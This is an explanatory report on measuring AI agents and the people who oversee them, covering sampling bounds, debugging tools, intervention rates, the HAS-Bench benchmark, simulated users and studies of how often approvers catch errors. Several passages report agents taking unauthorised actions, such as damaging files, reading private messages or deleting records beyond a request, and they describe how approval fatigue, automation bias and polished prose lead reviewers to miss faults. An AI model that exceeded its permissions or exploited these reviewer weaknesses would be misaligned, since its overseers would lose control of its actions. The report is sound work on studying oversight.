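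By the end, experts influenced the scores mostly through criteria that developers and a model applied. That may be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but it is less convincing evidence that an expert would approve of the answers, because nobody kept checking the developers' and model's ratings against new expert ratings. The team also treated a criterion as less important if most scores on it were perfect. This makes sense when choosing between models, but for the refund agent it could mean dropping the test for payments to the wrong customer because both versions passed.

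Some experts worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" and joked that it was after their job. The experts were more comfortable because the project belonged to their own university. A company that asks its refund staff to train a refund agent may find them less willing. The study explains why expert review can turn into something other than what was planned, but it can't show how common these problems are because Szymanski and colleagues observed only one team at one institution.

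### What 300 clean outputs can prove

Suppose the refund staff review 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the decisions are independent, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is just under 1 percent. If the agent made errors more often than that, an error-free sample of this size would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as the "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

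A bound of 1 percent allows up to 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The shop might accept that for clumsy wording or a refund that is a few pence out, but not for a refund paid to a stranger's card. If such a payment happens once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 300 has only about a 3 percent chance of including one.

Larger samples can support a tighter bound on the error rate, but the number of cases needed rises quickly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 2,995 critical cases without an error. By the same formula, a bound of 0.01 percent requires nearly 30,000, or about 5,000 hours of reading at ten minutes each. The paper proposes setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error and automating only when the upper bound for each is within its limit. Checking several limits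 together requires more cases. For 95 percent confidence in five limits at once, a standard correction raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 1 percent bound from 299 to 459 per limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change beliefs about a system's harm rate. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1 percent as at a rate half as high, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. But when the higher rate is 1 percent, a clean result on the same 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower one. Even a single failure would then favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate.

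Reviewers can look for rare errors more efficiently than by reading ever more ordinary cases. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, one that also flags borderline outputs, raises the rate of flagged cases. The shop could, for example, count every attempt to pay the wrong card, including those that the payment system blocked. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrated its samples where failures cluster, testing three small models on variations of school maths problems. For refunds, that might mean reading more of the large payments and the accounts that share an address. The shop would then have to weight the results before quoting an overall error rate, because the sample would no longer be representative.

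The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70 percent of errors and find none in 300 decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4 percent. If staff drew all 300 from outputs that the judge model scored as high-confidence, the bound applies only to such outputs.

The 300 decisions came from one model with one set of instructions, so after the shop replaces the model, they are evidence about a system it no longer runs. A bigger sample of old outputs can't solve this problem. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break existing workflows and that some teams kept older ones running for this reason. Rerunning the reference answers gives a quick check on familiar cases, but the count of clean production outputs has to start again from zero. A new refund policy or a Christmas rush can have a similar effect, because the requests change.

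### Finding the step that went wrong

A score shows that a run failed, but the developer still has to find out where. This is hard with several agents, because one agent's mistake may surface much later in another's work. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five Microsoft developers who had used AutoGen. The developers typically saved all the messages to one text file and read it afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 long messages. To test a fix, they had to restart the task and wait for the agents to reach the same point.

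Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to shorten this loop. It saves each agent's state before the agents process a new message. A developer can pause the agents and step through their messages one at a time, or go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from there. An overview chart shows each new attempt as a separate column, so the developer can see where it diverges from the original.

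Developers can edit an agent's message in AGDebugger to test why a run failed. Suppose the refund team fails after one agent asks another for "the customer's order". The developer can change the request to "the order for the kettle" and rerun from that point. If the team then succeeds, the vague request was probably the problem.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two web research questions that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One question was how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, and the failed run contained 71 messages. In the first part of the study, six participants looked for errors with the full tool on one question and, on the other, with a reduced version that let them read the messages but not reset them. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about 10 of the 15 minutes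 reading before they tried any changes.

In the second part, eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. They made 24 edits, of which 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Two participants succeeded, and both had edited messages near the start of the conversation. Later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because the earlier messages still influenced the model.

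Participants rated the ability to reset messages 4.9 out of 5, which is good evidence that developers want such a tool. The study doesn't show that the tool helps them find more faults, and two tasks with 14 people from one company are too few to determine whether it does. Participants also couldn't be sure that an edit had caused an improvement, because a model may respond differently to the same messages each time. Repeating the edit several times would help. *InconLens* (2026) makes a related criticism of AGDebugger and later tools, which focus on individual traces and do little to explain why an agent behaves differently from one run to the next.

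AGDebugger can return a web-browsing agent to roughly the page it was on, but its resets, like Caper's snapshots, can't reverse effects on the outside world. A developer who replays the refund agent's run needs a test version of the payment system, or each replay may refund the customer again.

### Why reviewers disagree

People can disagree about which agent caused a failure, even when they read the same trace carefully. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Each spent 23 to 31 hours on the task, which amounts to nearly half an hour of combined work per failure, and was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. When the experts voted on one another's uncertain cases, they disagreed at first and reached agreement through discussion.

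Some of the disagreement arises because there is more than one way to define which mistake caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule when a later agent has the job of checking. Suppose one refund agent misreads the purchase date and a checking agent lets it through. The first definition places the fault with the misreading, while the second places it with the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. A developer could reasonably repair either, but a team that hasn't chosen a definition will get inconsistent labels from competent reviewers.

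Even with a definition, experts working for Chen and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the exact step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two reviewers for *Harness-Bench* (2026) gave identical sets of error labels to 97 of 100 traces. The measures aren't directly comparable because the 97 percent isn't corrected for chance, but it is probably easier to agree on which kinds of error a trace contains than on which single step caused the run to fail.

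Faults are easier to locate with more complete records. In at least 21 percent of the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues judged that a developer couldn't reliably locate the fault from the agents' outputs alone. When an automated method also received the agents' inputs and the system's configuration, its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 17 to 30 percent. It named the right agent in 66 percent of cases. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Complete traces should help human reviewers too.

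Seeing someone else's verdict can also sway a reviewer. *Beyond Final Answers* and *Harness-Bench* both hid the model's labels from their human reviewers, and a company could do the same with the randomly selected part of its production sample. If staff see "high confidence" beside a refund decision before they read it, their agreement with the judge is weaker evidence that the judge is right.

Fluent writing is another likely source of bias. A polite, well-organised refund refusal that cites a policy clause looks competent even if the clause doesn't exist. A reviewer who gives one overall mark may reward the prose without looking up the clause. The developers whom Szymanski and colleagues observed left fluency out of their criteria because it applies to any language-model task and they wanted to measure the quality of the teaching advice. Fluency then earns no points directly, but it may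 still influence the other scores. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers check the order, the amount and the policy before they read the letter, and score each separately. Measuring disagreement between reviewers won't expose this bias if the same well-written mistake misleads all of them.

### What a falling intervention rate means

Companies often want a single number for how much help an agent needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, propose this one:

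intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A mandatory gate is a human intervention that the ordinary workflow can't continue without, such as a required check before a laboratory instrument starts. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and limits that a person sets at the beginning do not count if the agent can otherwise proceed.

Suppose each refund request involves four consequential decisions: which order it concerns, whether the customer qualifies, how much to pay and where to send the money. If a person must approve every payment, the rate is one gate per four decisions, or 25 percent. If the shop requires approval for only one payment in five, the rate falls to 5 percent, even though the agent hasn't improved. The rate also depends on what the shop counts as a decision. Splitting "how much to pay" into price and postage would lower it without changing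 anything else.

This measure describes the rules of the workflow, whereas Anthropic's figures for how often people interrupted Claude Code per turn or stepped in per session describe what people actually did. A gate counts towards the formula even if the person clicks "accept" without looking. Inattention therefore lowers the formula's rate only when people tire of a gate and remove it, but it immediately lowers a count of actual corrections.

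Such a count can be ambiguous, as this invented example shows. In each row, the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and a person reviews them all.

| Situation | Errors the agent makes | Errors people correct | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The agent improves | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The requests get easier | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewers pay less attention | 100 | 40 | 60 |

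The correction rate falls from 8 to 4 percent of requests both when the agent improves and when the reviewers lose attention. Half as many errors reach customers as before in the first case, and three times as many in the second. A manager who sees only the correction rate can't tell the two cases apart, and might respond to the second by removing the remaining reviewers.

A shift to easier requests is harder to detect, because all the numbers look the same as they would for a better agent. The difference appears when difficult requests return, perhaps after a product recall. The shop could find out whether the agent had changed by running each version on the same reference cases. To test the reviewers, it could have a second person recheck a random sample of accepted decisions, or plant a few known errors among the drafts, much as Anthropic placed a dangerous command in its testers' sessions.

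Because an agent's autonomy is weak evidence of its competence, Li and colleagues suggest reporting the intervention rate alongside how often the agent completes its work without a mandatory gate, with a separate limit on unsafe or invalid runs. For the refund agent, the most useful figure to report with the intervention rate would be the error rate among decisions that people had already accepted.

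## Does human participation improve results, and how much is enough?

An intervention rate measures how often people step in, not whether they improve the work. To measure improvement, researchers have to give an agent the same tasks with and without a person. Wu, Huang and colleagues did this in July 2026 with HAS-Bench, a benchmark of 397 tasks in six domains, which they ran with five language models.

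Adding a person, played in every case by a language model, raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 53 points, and in a few cases the share fell. Because the people were simulated, the results are better evidence of what a patient, well-informed helper can add than of what a busy developer would.

### The same task at three levels

The tasks in HAS-Bench cover customer service for a retailer (94 tasks), a telecoms company (100) and an airline (31), as well as coding (115), research planning (30) and bargaining (27). The benchmark follows the Human Agency Scale, which runs from A1, full automation, to A5, where the person leads the work. Wu and colleagues defined settings for all five levels but tested only A1, A3 and A4. They left out A2, where a person only confirms key steps, because they thought it too close to A1 to add much. That omission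 leaves a gap, since A2 is the level most like an approval gate before a release.

At A1, the agent has no tools for contacting anyone, and its prompt doesn't mention a person. At A3, it has three extra tools for requesting clarification, feedback or control. In a control request, the agent asks the person to authorise an action or carry it out. After calling one of these tools, the agent pauses until the reply arrives in its memory. The person at A3 answers requests but doesn't normally volunteer anything. At A4, the agent has the same tools, but the person can also give input unprompted, and the agent is told to give that input high priority.

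In the airline rebooking task, the agent picks the wrong cabin when it works alone but succeeds in both runs with a person, one at A3 and one at A4. At A3 it makes three requests, one through each channel. At A4 it makes seven, including separate questions about the airport, the price and the dates. The four extra requests make the conversation longer without improving the result.

A task counts as passed only if every part of its check succeeds. A separate Task Score gives partial credit, so an agent that finds the right flights but omits a required step may still earn something. Wu and colleagues also calculate a rescue rate:

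rescue rate = tasks that fail at A1 but pass at A3 ÷ tasks that fail at A1

To assess the process, a judge model rates whether the agent's questions were useful, whether it acted on feedback, and whether its requests for permission were justified. The software also records the share of steps the person took.

### The best result and the typical one

The two most impressive figures, a rescue rate of 65.4 percent and a Task Score gain of 36.7 points, both come from GPT-4.1 on the 30 research tasks. Working alone, it passed four tasks and failed 26. With a person, it passed 17 of those 26 (the rescue rate) but failed one of the four it had passed alone, for a total of 20 passes.

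The averages across the six domains are much lower.

| Model | Change in tasks passed, A1 to A3 (points) | Change in Task Score (points) | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | +20.5 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | Under 1% |

The pass rate rose in 17 of the 30 combinations of five models and six domains, stayed the same in nine and fell in four. The median rescue rate was about 7.5 percent, far below the maximum.

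Two of the four declines were in the airline domain, even though the worked example comes from there. GPT-4.1 passed five of the 31 airline tasks alone and three with a person, while DeepSeek-V3 went from four to two. These differences are small and could be due to chance, especially since each model attempted each task only once per setting. GPT-4.1's Task Score on these tasks rose by 10.5 points with a person, so the person seems to have helped it get more of each task right but not pass more tasks.

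The agent also has to be able to use the help. In the coding domain, the person contributed 41 percent of the steps in Llama-3.1-8B's runs, but the model produced a usable output in only 36 percent of tasks and its pass rate didn't change. In the research domain, Claude Sonnet 4 hardly consulted the person. It delivered a proposal in 87 percent of tasks, but none passed. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might use human help better or need it less often, and HAS-Bench can't show which effect is larger.

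The choice of tasks also favours human participation. During construction, a panel of language models reviewed each scenario, with instructions to exclude any that an agent with the same information and permissions could complete identically without a person. Many of the remaining tasks give the person facts that the agent can't look up, so an agent working alone on a retail task may have no way to learn what the customer wants. Part of the gain at A3 comes from information that a clearer request would have contained, so 8.4 points isn't a reliable estimate of the benefit on an ordinary mix of work.

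### When more involvement makes things worse

Wu and colleagues tested higher human agency by running GPT-4.1 on the coding and research tasks at all three levels. The agent has a full description of these tasks from the start, so the comparison with A1 is fairer.

| Domain | Passed at A1 | Passed at A3 | Passed at A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

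Coding improved by similar amounts at each step. In research, nearly all of the benefit came from moving to A3, and the further gain at A4 was a single task.

A4 passed 27 tasks that A3 failed, but failed 13 that A3 passed. In coding it gained 19 tasks and lost six, while in research it gained eight and lost seven. A judge model attributed seven of the 13 losses to premature intervention and six to redundant or distracting input. It classified none of the input as misleading, so if its classifications are right, human input can cause a task to fail without being misleading.

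In this experiment, the person provided prepared information once, at a fixed turn, although the label A4 suggests a person leading the work. A real developer could look at what the agent was doing before interrupting. The result is therefore good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence about people who choose when to interrupt.

Wu and colleagues also switched each of the three channels on and off separately. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1's A1 failures that became successes under each arrangement, grouped by the main reason the task needed a person.

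| Why the task needs a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has facts the agent lacks | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Some requirements are unstated | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people have a say | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Drafts need repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changes midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

In four of the five rows, a single channel rescued more tasks than all three together. Some of the gaps are small, but the pattern makes sense because learning an unstated requirement helps most before the agent commits to a design, and feedback helps most once there is a draft to criticise. For the shop's discount bug, one question about which codes may combine could help more than several rounds of comments on the finished checkout.

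Control was essential only where an action needed permission. On those tasks, GPT-4.1 avoided unauthorised actions every time with control alone, but only about half the time with clarification or feedback alone. However, a run counts as safe if somebody approved each protected action beforehand, whether or not they should have, so an approver who accepts everything gets the same safety score as a careful one.

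### The people in HAS-Bench were language models

GPT-4.1 simulated the human by default and judged the written outcomes. It was also the agent in the research runs that produced the headline figures.

Wu and colleagues tested on 60 tasks whether the choice of simulator mattered. GPT-4.1 passed 15 percent of the tasks alone, 26.7 percent with another copy of GPT-4.1 playing the person, and 40 percent with DeepSeek-V3 in that role. Every simulator they tried improved the result, but the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. Four human reviewers also judged 91 percent of 79 scenarios acceptable, but they reviewed the design of the tasks, which doesn't establish that the simulated people behaved like real ones.

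Research on a closely related benchmark gives reason to doubt that they did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of one of HAS-Bench's two sources. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models tested as customers, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one.

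The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They gave more details at once, stayed polite and rarely got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of messages from people. A real customer may type "need help with a return" and wait, so the agent has to work out what to ask.

Real participants also disagreed with the benchmark about what counted as success. They judged 71 percent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgment is clearly better, because the automatic check can reject a valid alternative solution, while a customer can't see the database and may be happy with a booking that is wrong.

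Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result would not correct for this, because simulation can err in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench's retail tasks. On tasks where GPT-4o had succeeded 60 percent of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people. Some of that second difference is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row.

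Results also depend on who the person is, and the difference between one collaborator and another can be far larger than the average benefit of having one. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person three personalities in each domain while keeping the task and the person's authority the same. The gap between the best and worst personalities was 33 points in the research domain and 63 in bargaining.

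The simulated person in HAS-Bench always replies, knows the relevant facts, and has no other work to do. The benchmark shows that capable agents can benefit from such a person, but it doesn't measure how much they would benefit from someone who is tired or has many other requests waiting. Real people may still help as much or more in some domains. For example, an experienced programmer might spot a flaw that GPT-4.1 would miss.

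### AutoGen's three hints

In 2023, Wu, Bansal and colleagues made the same assumption more openly in an early demonstration of human help in a multi-agent framework. They selected a geometry problem that neither AutoGen nor the systems they compared it with had solved in three attempts. They set the human input mode of AutoGen's user proxy to ALWAYS and gave it prepared hints. With these hints, AutoGen solved the problem in all three trials.

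The problem asks for the plane that bisects the angle between two given planes and passes through the point (−5, −1, −5). The first hint tells the agent that its idea is wrong and that any point on the bisecting plane is equally far from both given planes. That produces this equation:

|3x − 6y + 2z + 5| ÷ 7 = |4x − 12y + 3z − 3| ÷ 13

The next hint is to remove the absolute values by considering two cases, which gives two candidate planes:

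11x + 6y + 5z + 86 = 0

67x − 162y + 47z + 44 = 0

The last hint is to use the given point to choose between the two equations. At that point, the left side of the first equation is zero and the left side of the other is −364, so the first is the answer. The hints give the agent the whole method, so it only has to do the algebra.

The other systems received the same hints. ChatGPT with its code interpreter and ChatGPT with a mathematics plugin each succeeded in two of three trials, while AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, failed all three. The test is reasonable evidence that AutoGen could take instructions partway through a task. Three trials on one problem can't establish that it did this better than ChatGPT, and they are even weaker evidence about human supervision.

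The person giving the hints already knew the answer, so they could be certain that the agent had gone wrong and knew which idea it was missing. A developer reviewing the checkout fix has to work out both. They may accept a faulty fix that passes its tests, or notice a fault and misdiagnose it. They may also interrupt a correct solution because it looks unfamiliar. That couldn't happen in AutoGen's test, where the script began only after a wrong answer.

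In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of simulated workplace tasks, hand-written hints raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. Repeated attempts by the agent to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. The paper attributes the gap to the agent's weakness at exploring on its own and at summarising and using its experience. The gain from the hints reflects the value of those particular hints more than what a typical supervisor would contribute.

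### An hour with real people

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* tested ten people who had no script, mostly young data scientists with no particular expertise in language models. They guided a team of four agents in one-hour sessions. The agents wrote small programs that could turn a title and abstract into a full survey paper. The resulting paper was scored automatically against a hidden reference document on features such as structure, content and length.

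| How the hour was spent | Average score over three runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Human guidance throughout | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 30 minutes of guidance, then 30 automated | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| 50 minutes of guidance, then 10 automated | 46.9 | 59.2 |

Guidance throughout scored lower than no guidance. This is the clearest case here of real people making a result worse, although the gap is about three points and there were only three runs of each kind. The score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a participant could have made the paper more useful but less similar to the reference.

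The best arrangement still consisted mostly of human guidance, with 50 minutes of it followed by ten minutes of automation. This doesn't support the idea that a quick briefing is enough, and cutting the guidance to 30 minutes lowered the average. It is unclear why the last ten minutes helped so much. One plausible reason is speed, since the agents produced about 60 candidate programs in that time, far more than a person could have reviewed. The participants may have pointed the agents in the right direction and then slowed them down.

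Much of what participants contributed was ordinary information, such as which databases were available and where to find login details. After one such correction, the coding agent produced valid requests on its next attempt. Without this information, an agent could repeatedly try to use a library that wasn't installed. Participants also got tired during long sessions, which is another reason to concentrate their help where it matters.

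The paper proposes that the system predict the benefit of each possible human intervention, then choose the set with the greatest total benefit that people have time for. It should ask for help only when the agent's chance of success is below an acceptable level. The benefit is hard to predict before anyone has intervened, and in the experiments people set the triggers by hand or the system used simple rules of thumb.

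### How often should someone check?

A simple calculation helps to separate the number of checks from their quality. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, each of which succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one faulty step ruins the result. The chance that all 50 succeed is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, or about 60 percent

Now suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps. A block of ten is correct with probability r = 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904. If the person finds and repairs a share d of the faulty blocks, the chance that all five blocks end up correct is:

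[r + d(1 − r)]^5

A person who repairs 80 percent of faulty blocks raises the success rate from 60 to about 91 percent, while one who repairs only 20 percent raises it to about 67 percent. Both stop the agent five times, so counting interventions would not show this difference.

Changing the number of checks has surprisingly little effect.

| When the person checks | Repairs 20% of faults | Repairs 80% of faults |
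|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% |
| Once, at the end | 68% | 92% |
| Every ten steps | 67% | 91% |
| After every step | 67% | 90% |

A single final check even gives a slightly better result, because the formula lets the person repair any number of mistakes at once. This doesn't justify leaving all review to the end, because the calculation assumes that a person is equally good at finding a fault in one step and in fifty. In practice, a long history is harder to review, but someone who has to approve every step may stop reading. The best interval therefore depends on how the detection rate changes with the size and number of reviews, which has to be measured on real reviewers.

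The calculation also assumes that mistakes can be fully repaired once they are found. If the deployment agent deletes the shop's old discount records at step 12, a check at step 20 may find the mistake too late, so one check before an irreversible step can be worth more than several after it. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that asks an expert for help after a set number of failures. On a task that involved crafting a stone pickaxe, allowing three failures instead of one cut the human share of the work from nearly 30 percent to 10 percent. But on tasks with several stages, too much autonomy made the agent more likely to reach a state it couldn't recover from.

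The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the agent's steps are independent of each other, and that the person's checks are too. Agents' errors often cluster in difficult jobs, which leaves more of the other jobs free of errors. For the same average reliability per step, the unaided success rate would then be higher than 60 percent. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, so one error doesn't always ruin the result. A reviewer who has misunderstood the discount rules is likely to miss the same kind of fault at every check.

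Finally, the formula assumes that the person never damages correct work. Suppose each check also spoils a share b of the correct blocks. The chance of success becomes:

[r(1 − b) + d(1 − r)]^5

The checks stop being worthwhile when b, the share of correct blocks the person spoils, reaches d(1 − r) ÷ r. That is about 8.5 percent for the person who repairs 80 percent of faulty blocks. For the one who repairs 20 percent, it is 2.1 percent, so spoiling one correct block in 47 would cancel the benefit. Damage on that scale is plausible, since GPT-4.1 failed 13 (16 percent) of the 80 coding and research tasks it had previously passed when Wu and colleagues moved it from A3 to A4. The move was still worthwhile overall because twice as many tasks went from fail to pass.

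## Do people who approve agent actions catch the errors?

Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode. That rate alone can't show how well they review. It suggests that people click through prompts without reading them, but attentive people would also accept nearly everything if their agent rarely proposed anything harmful.

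Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. Two people each refuse 70 of the 1,000, one after reading the requests carefully and the other at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful requests refused | 8 | 0.7 on average |
| Detection rate | 80% | 7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 62 | 69.3 on average |

The careful reviewer stops about eleven times as many harmful actions as the random reviewer, who has a 48 percent chance of stopping none. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the ten harmful requests, would accept 99 percent of requests, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean worse reviewing.

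An acceptance rate does limit the detection rate if harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, someone who refused 70 requests would approve at least 30 of the harmful ones. Coding agents presumably propose harmful actions much less than 10% of the time.

Anthropic didn't publish a human detection rate alongside the 93 percent figure. Some of the 52 unauthorised actions in its March test came from sessions where an employee had refused the action, so people catch some unauthorised actions. But the set can't show what share they catch, because it excludes actions that nobody noticed at the time or later.

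Anthropic's August test is more informative because every session contained a known dangerous command, which the testers refused about 14 percent of the time. If they refused requests overall as often as the users in March did, they caught only twice as many dangerous commands as they would have by refusing at random. This comparison is rough because the two refusal rates come from different people and sessions.

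### Why people approve harmful requests

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving too many requests. A developer who has approved forty harmless test runs may approve the forty-first request just as quickly, even though it would delete the shop's old discount records. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. They also skipped reviews when short of time, so repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust.

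An approval prompt can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often users prevented it.

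Even well-rested people with informative prompts can make mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is anchoring, in which seeing a proposal before forming a view of their own influences people's judgment. For example, a developer asked to approve a list of records to delete may check whether the list looks reasonable instead of checking whether the accountants still need any of the records.

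To judge an action well, an approver also needs situation awareness, meaning the ability to perceive and understand the current state of whatever the system affects. A developer who returns after twenty minutes may be asked to approve emptying a folder without knowing that the agent has moved last year's records into it. The approval prompt may describe the deletion accurately but not mention that the records are there.

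In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The system takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases, which they are now less able to handle.

Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from other kinds of automation.

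| Mechanism | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | People describe it in interviews and surveys | Repeated alerts in hospital software |
| Automation bias | People accept wrong results because the agent's process looks reasonable | Systems that recommend decisions |
| Anchoring | Little direct evidence | People who see an AI's decision before making their own |
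| Loss of situation awareness | Developers say they feel distant from code that an agent wrote | Supervision of aircraft and unmanned vehicles |
| Loss of skill | A few people report it | Doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance |

The older research is a good reason to expect the same problems with agents, but it can't show how large they are. A pilot monitors one familiar kind of system, whereas a developer might judge a database command, a test result and rewritten checkout code within ten minutes.

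### Experiments that count missed errors

Three experiments published in 2026 measured how often people caught an agent's errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through one day of errands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly.

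| Test | What the person had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August test | A dangerous command in a coding session | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Faulty code that passed the available checks | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer, using the agent's ordinary activity log | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Yan | An action outside the user's request, with approval required for every action | 142 of 238 (60%) |

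The 13 of 24 doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the published averages and the design of the study.

These tests differ too much to give a typical rate at which people catch errors. The three experiments probably overstate how well people do in everyday use, because errors were common and judging the agent's work was part of the task. A developer whose agent makes a serious mistake once a month has much less reason to keep checking. In the experiments, the coding agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, half the web answers were wrong, and seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the request.

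In the Python study, each participant received correct code twice, code that visibly failed its checks twice, and code with a silent defect twice, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still handed over the code with the silent defect unresolved in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 43 include any cases in which a participant noticed the defect but failed to repair it. Participants resolved 39 percent of silent defects on average, but the rate ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

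A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds up, an agent that sometimes fails visibly may get better supervision than one whose mistakes are all subtle.

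Yan's participants did distinguish between requests. Those who had to decide on every action allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required and 40 percent of those that went beyond it. The 40 percent overstates their mistakes, because users sometimes welcome actions that go beyond the task. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have liked the idea. Excluding that call lowers the rate to 32 percent. Still, about a third of participants let the assistant read their private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

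In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used the browsing agent on tasks that included comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. If a reasonable plan contains a bad step, a reviewer who judges only the plan will miss it.

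### How developers review an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, rely on this study for much of what they write about coding agents.

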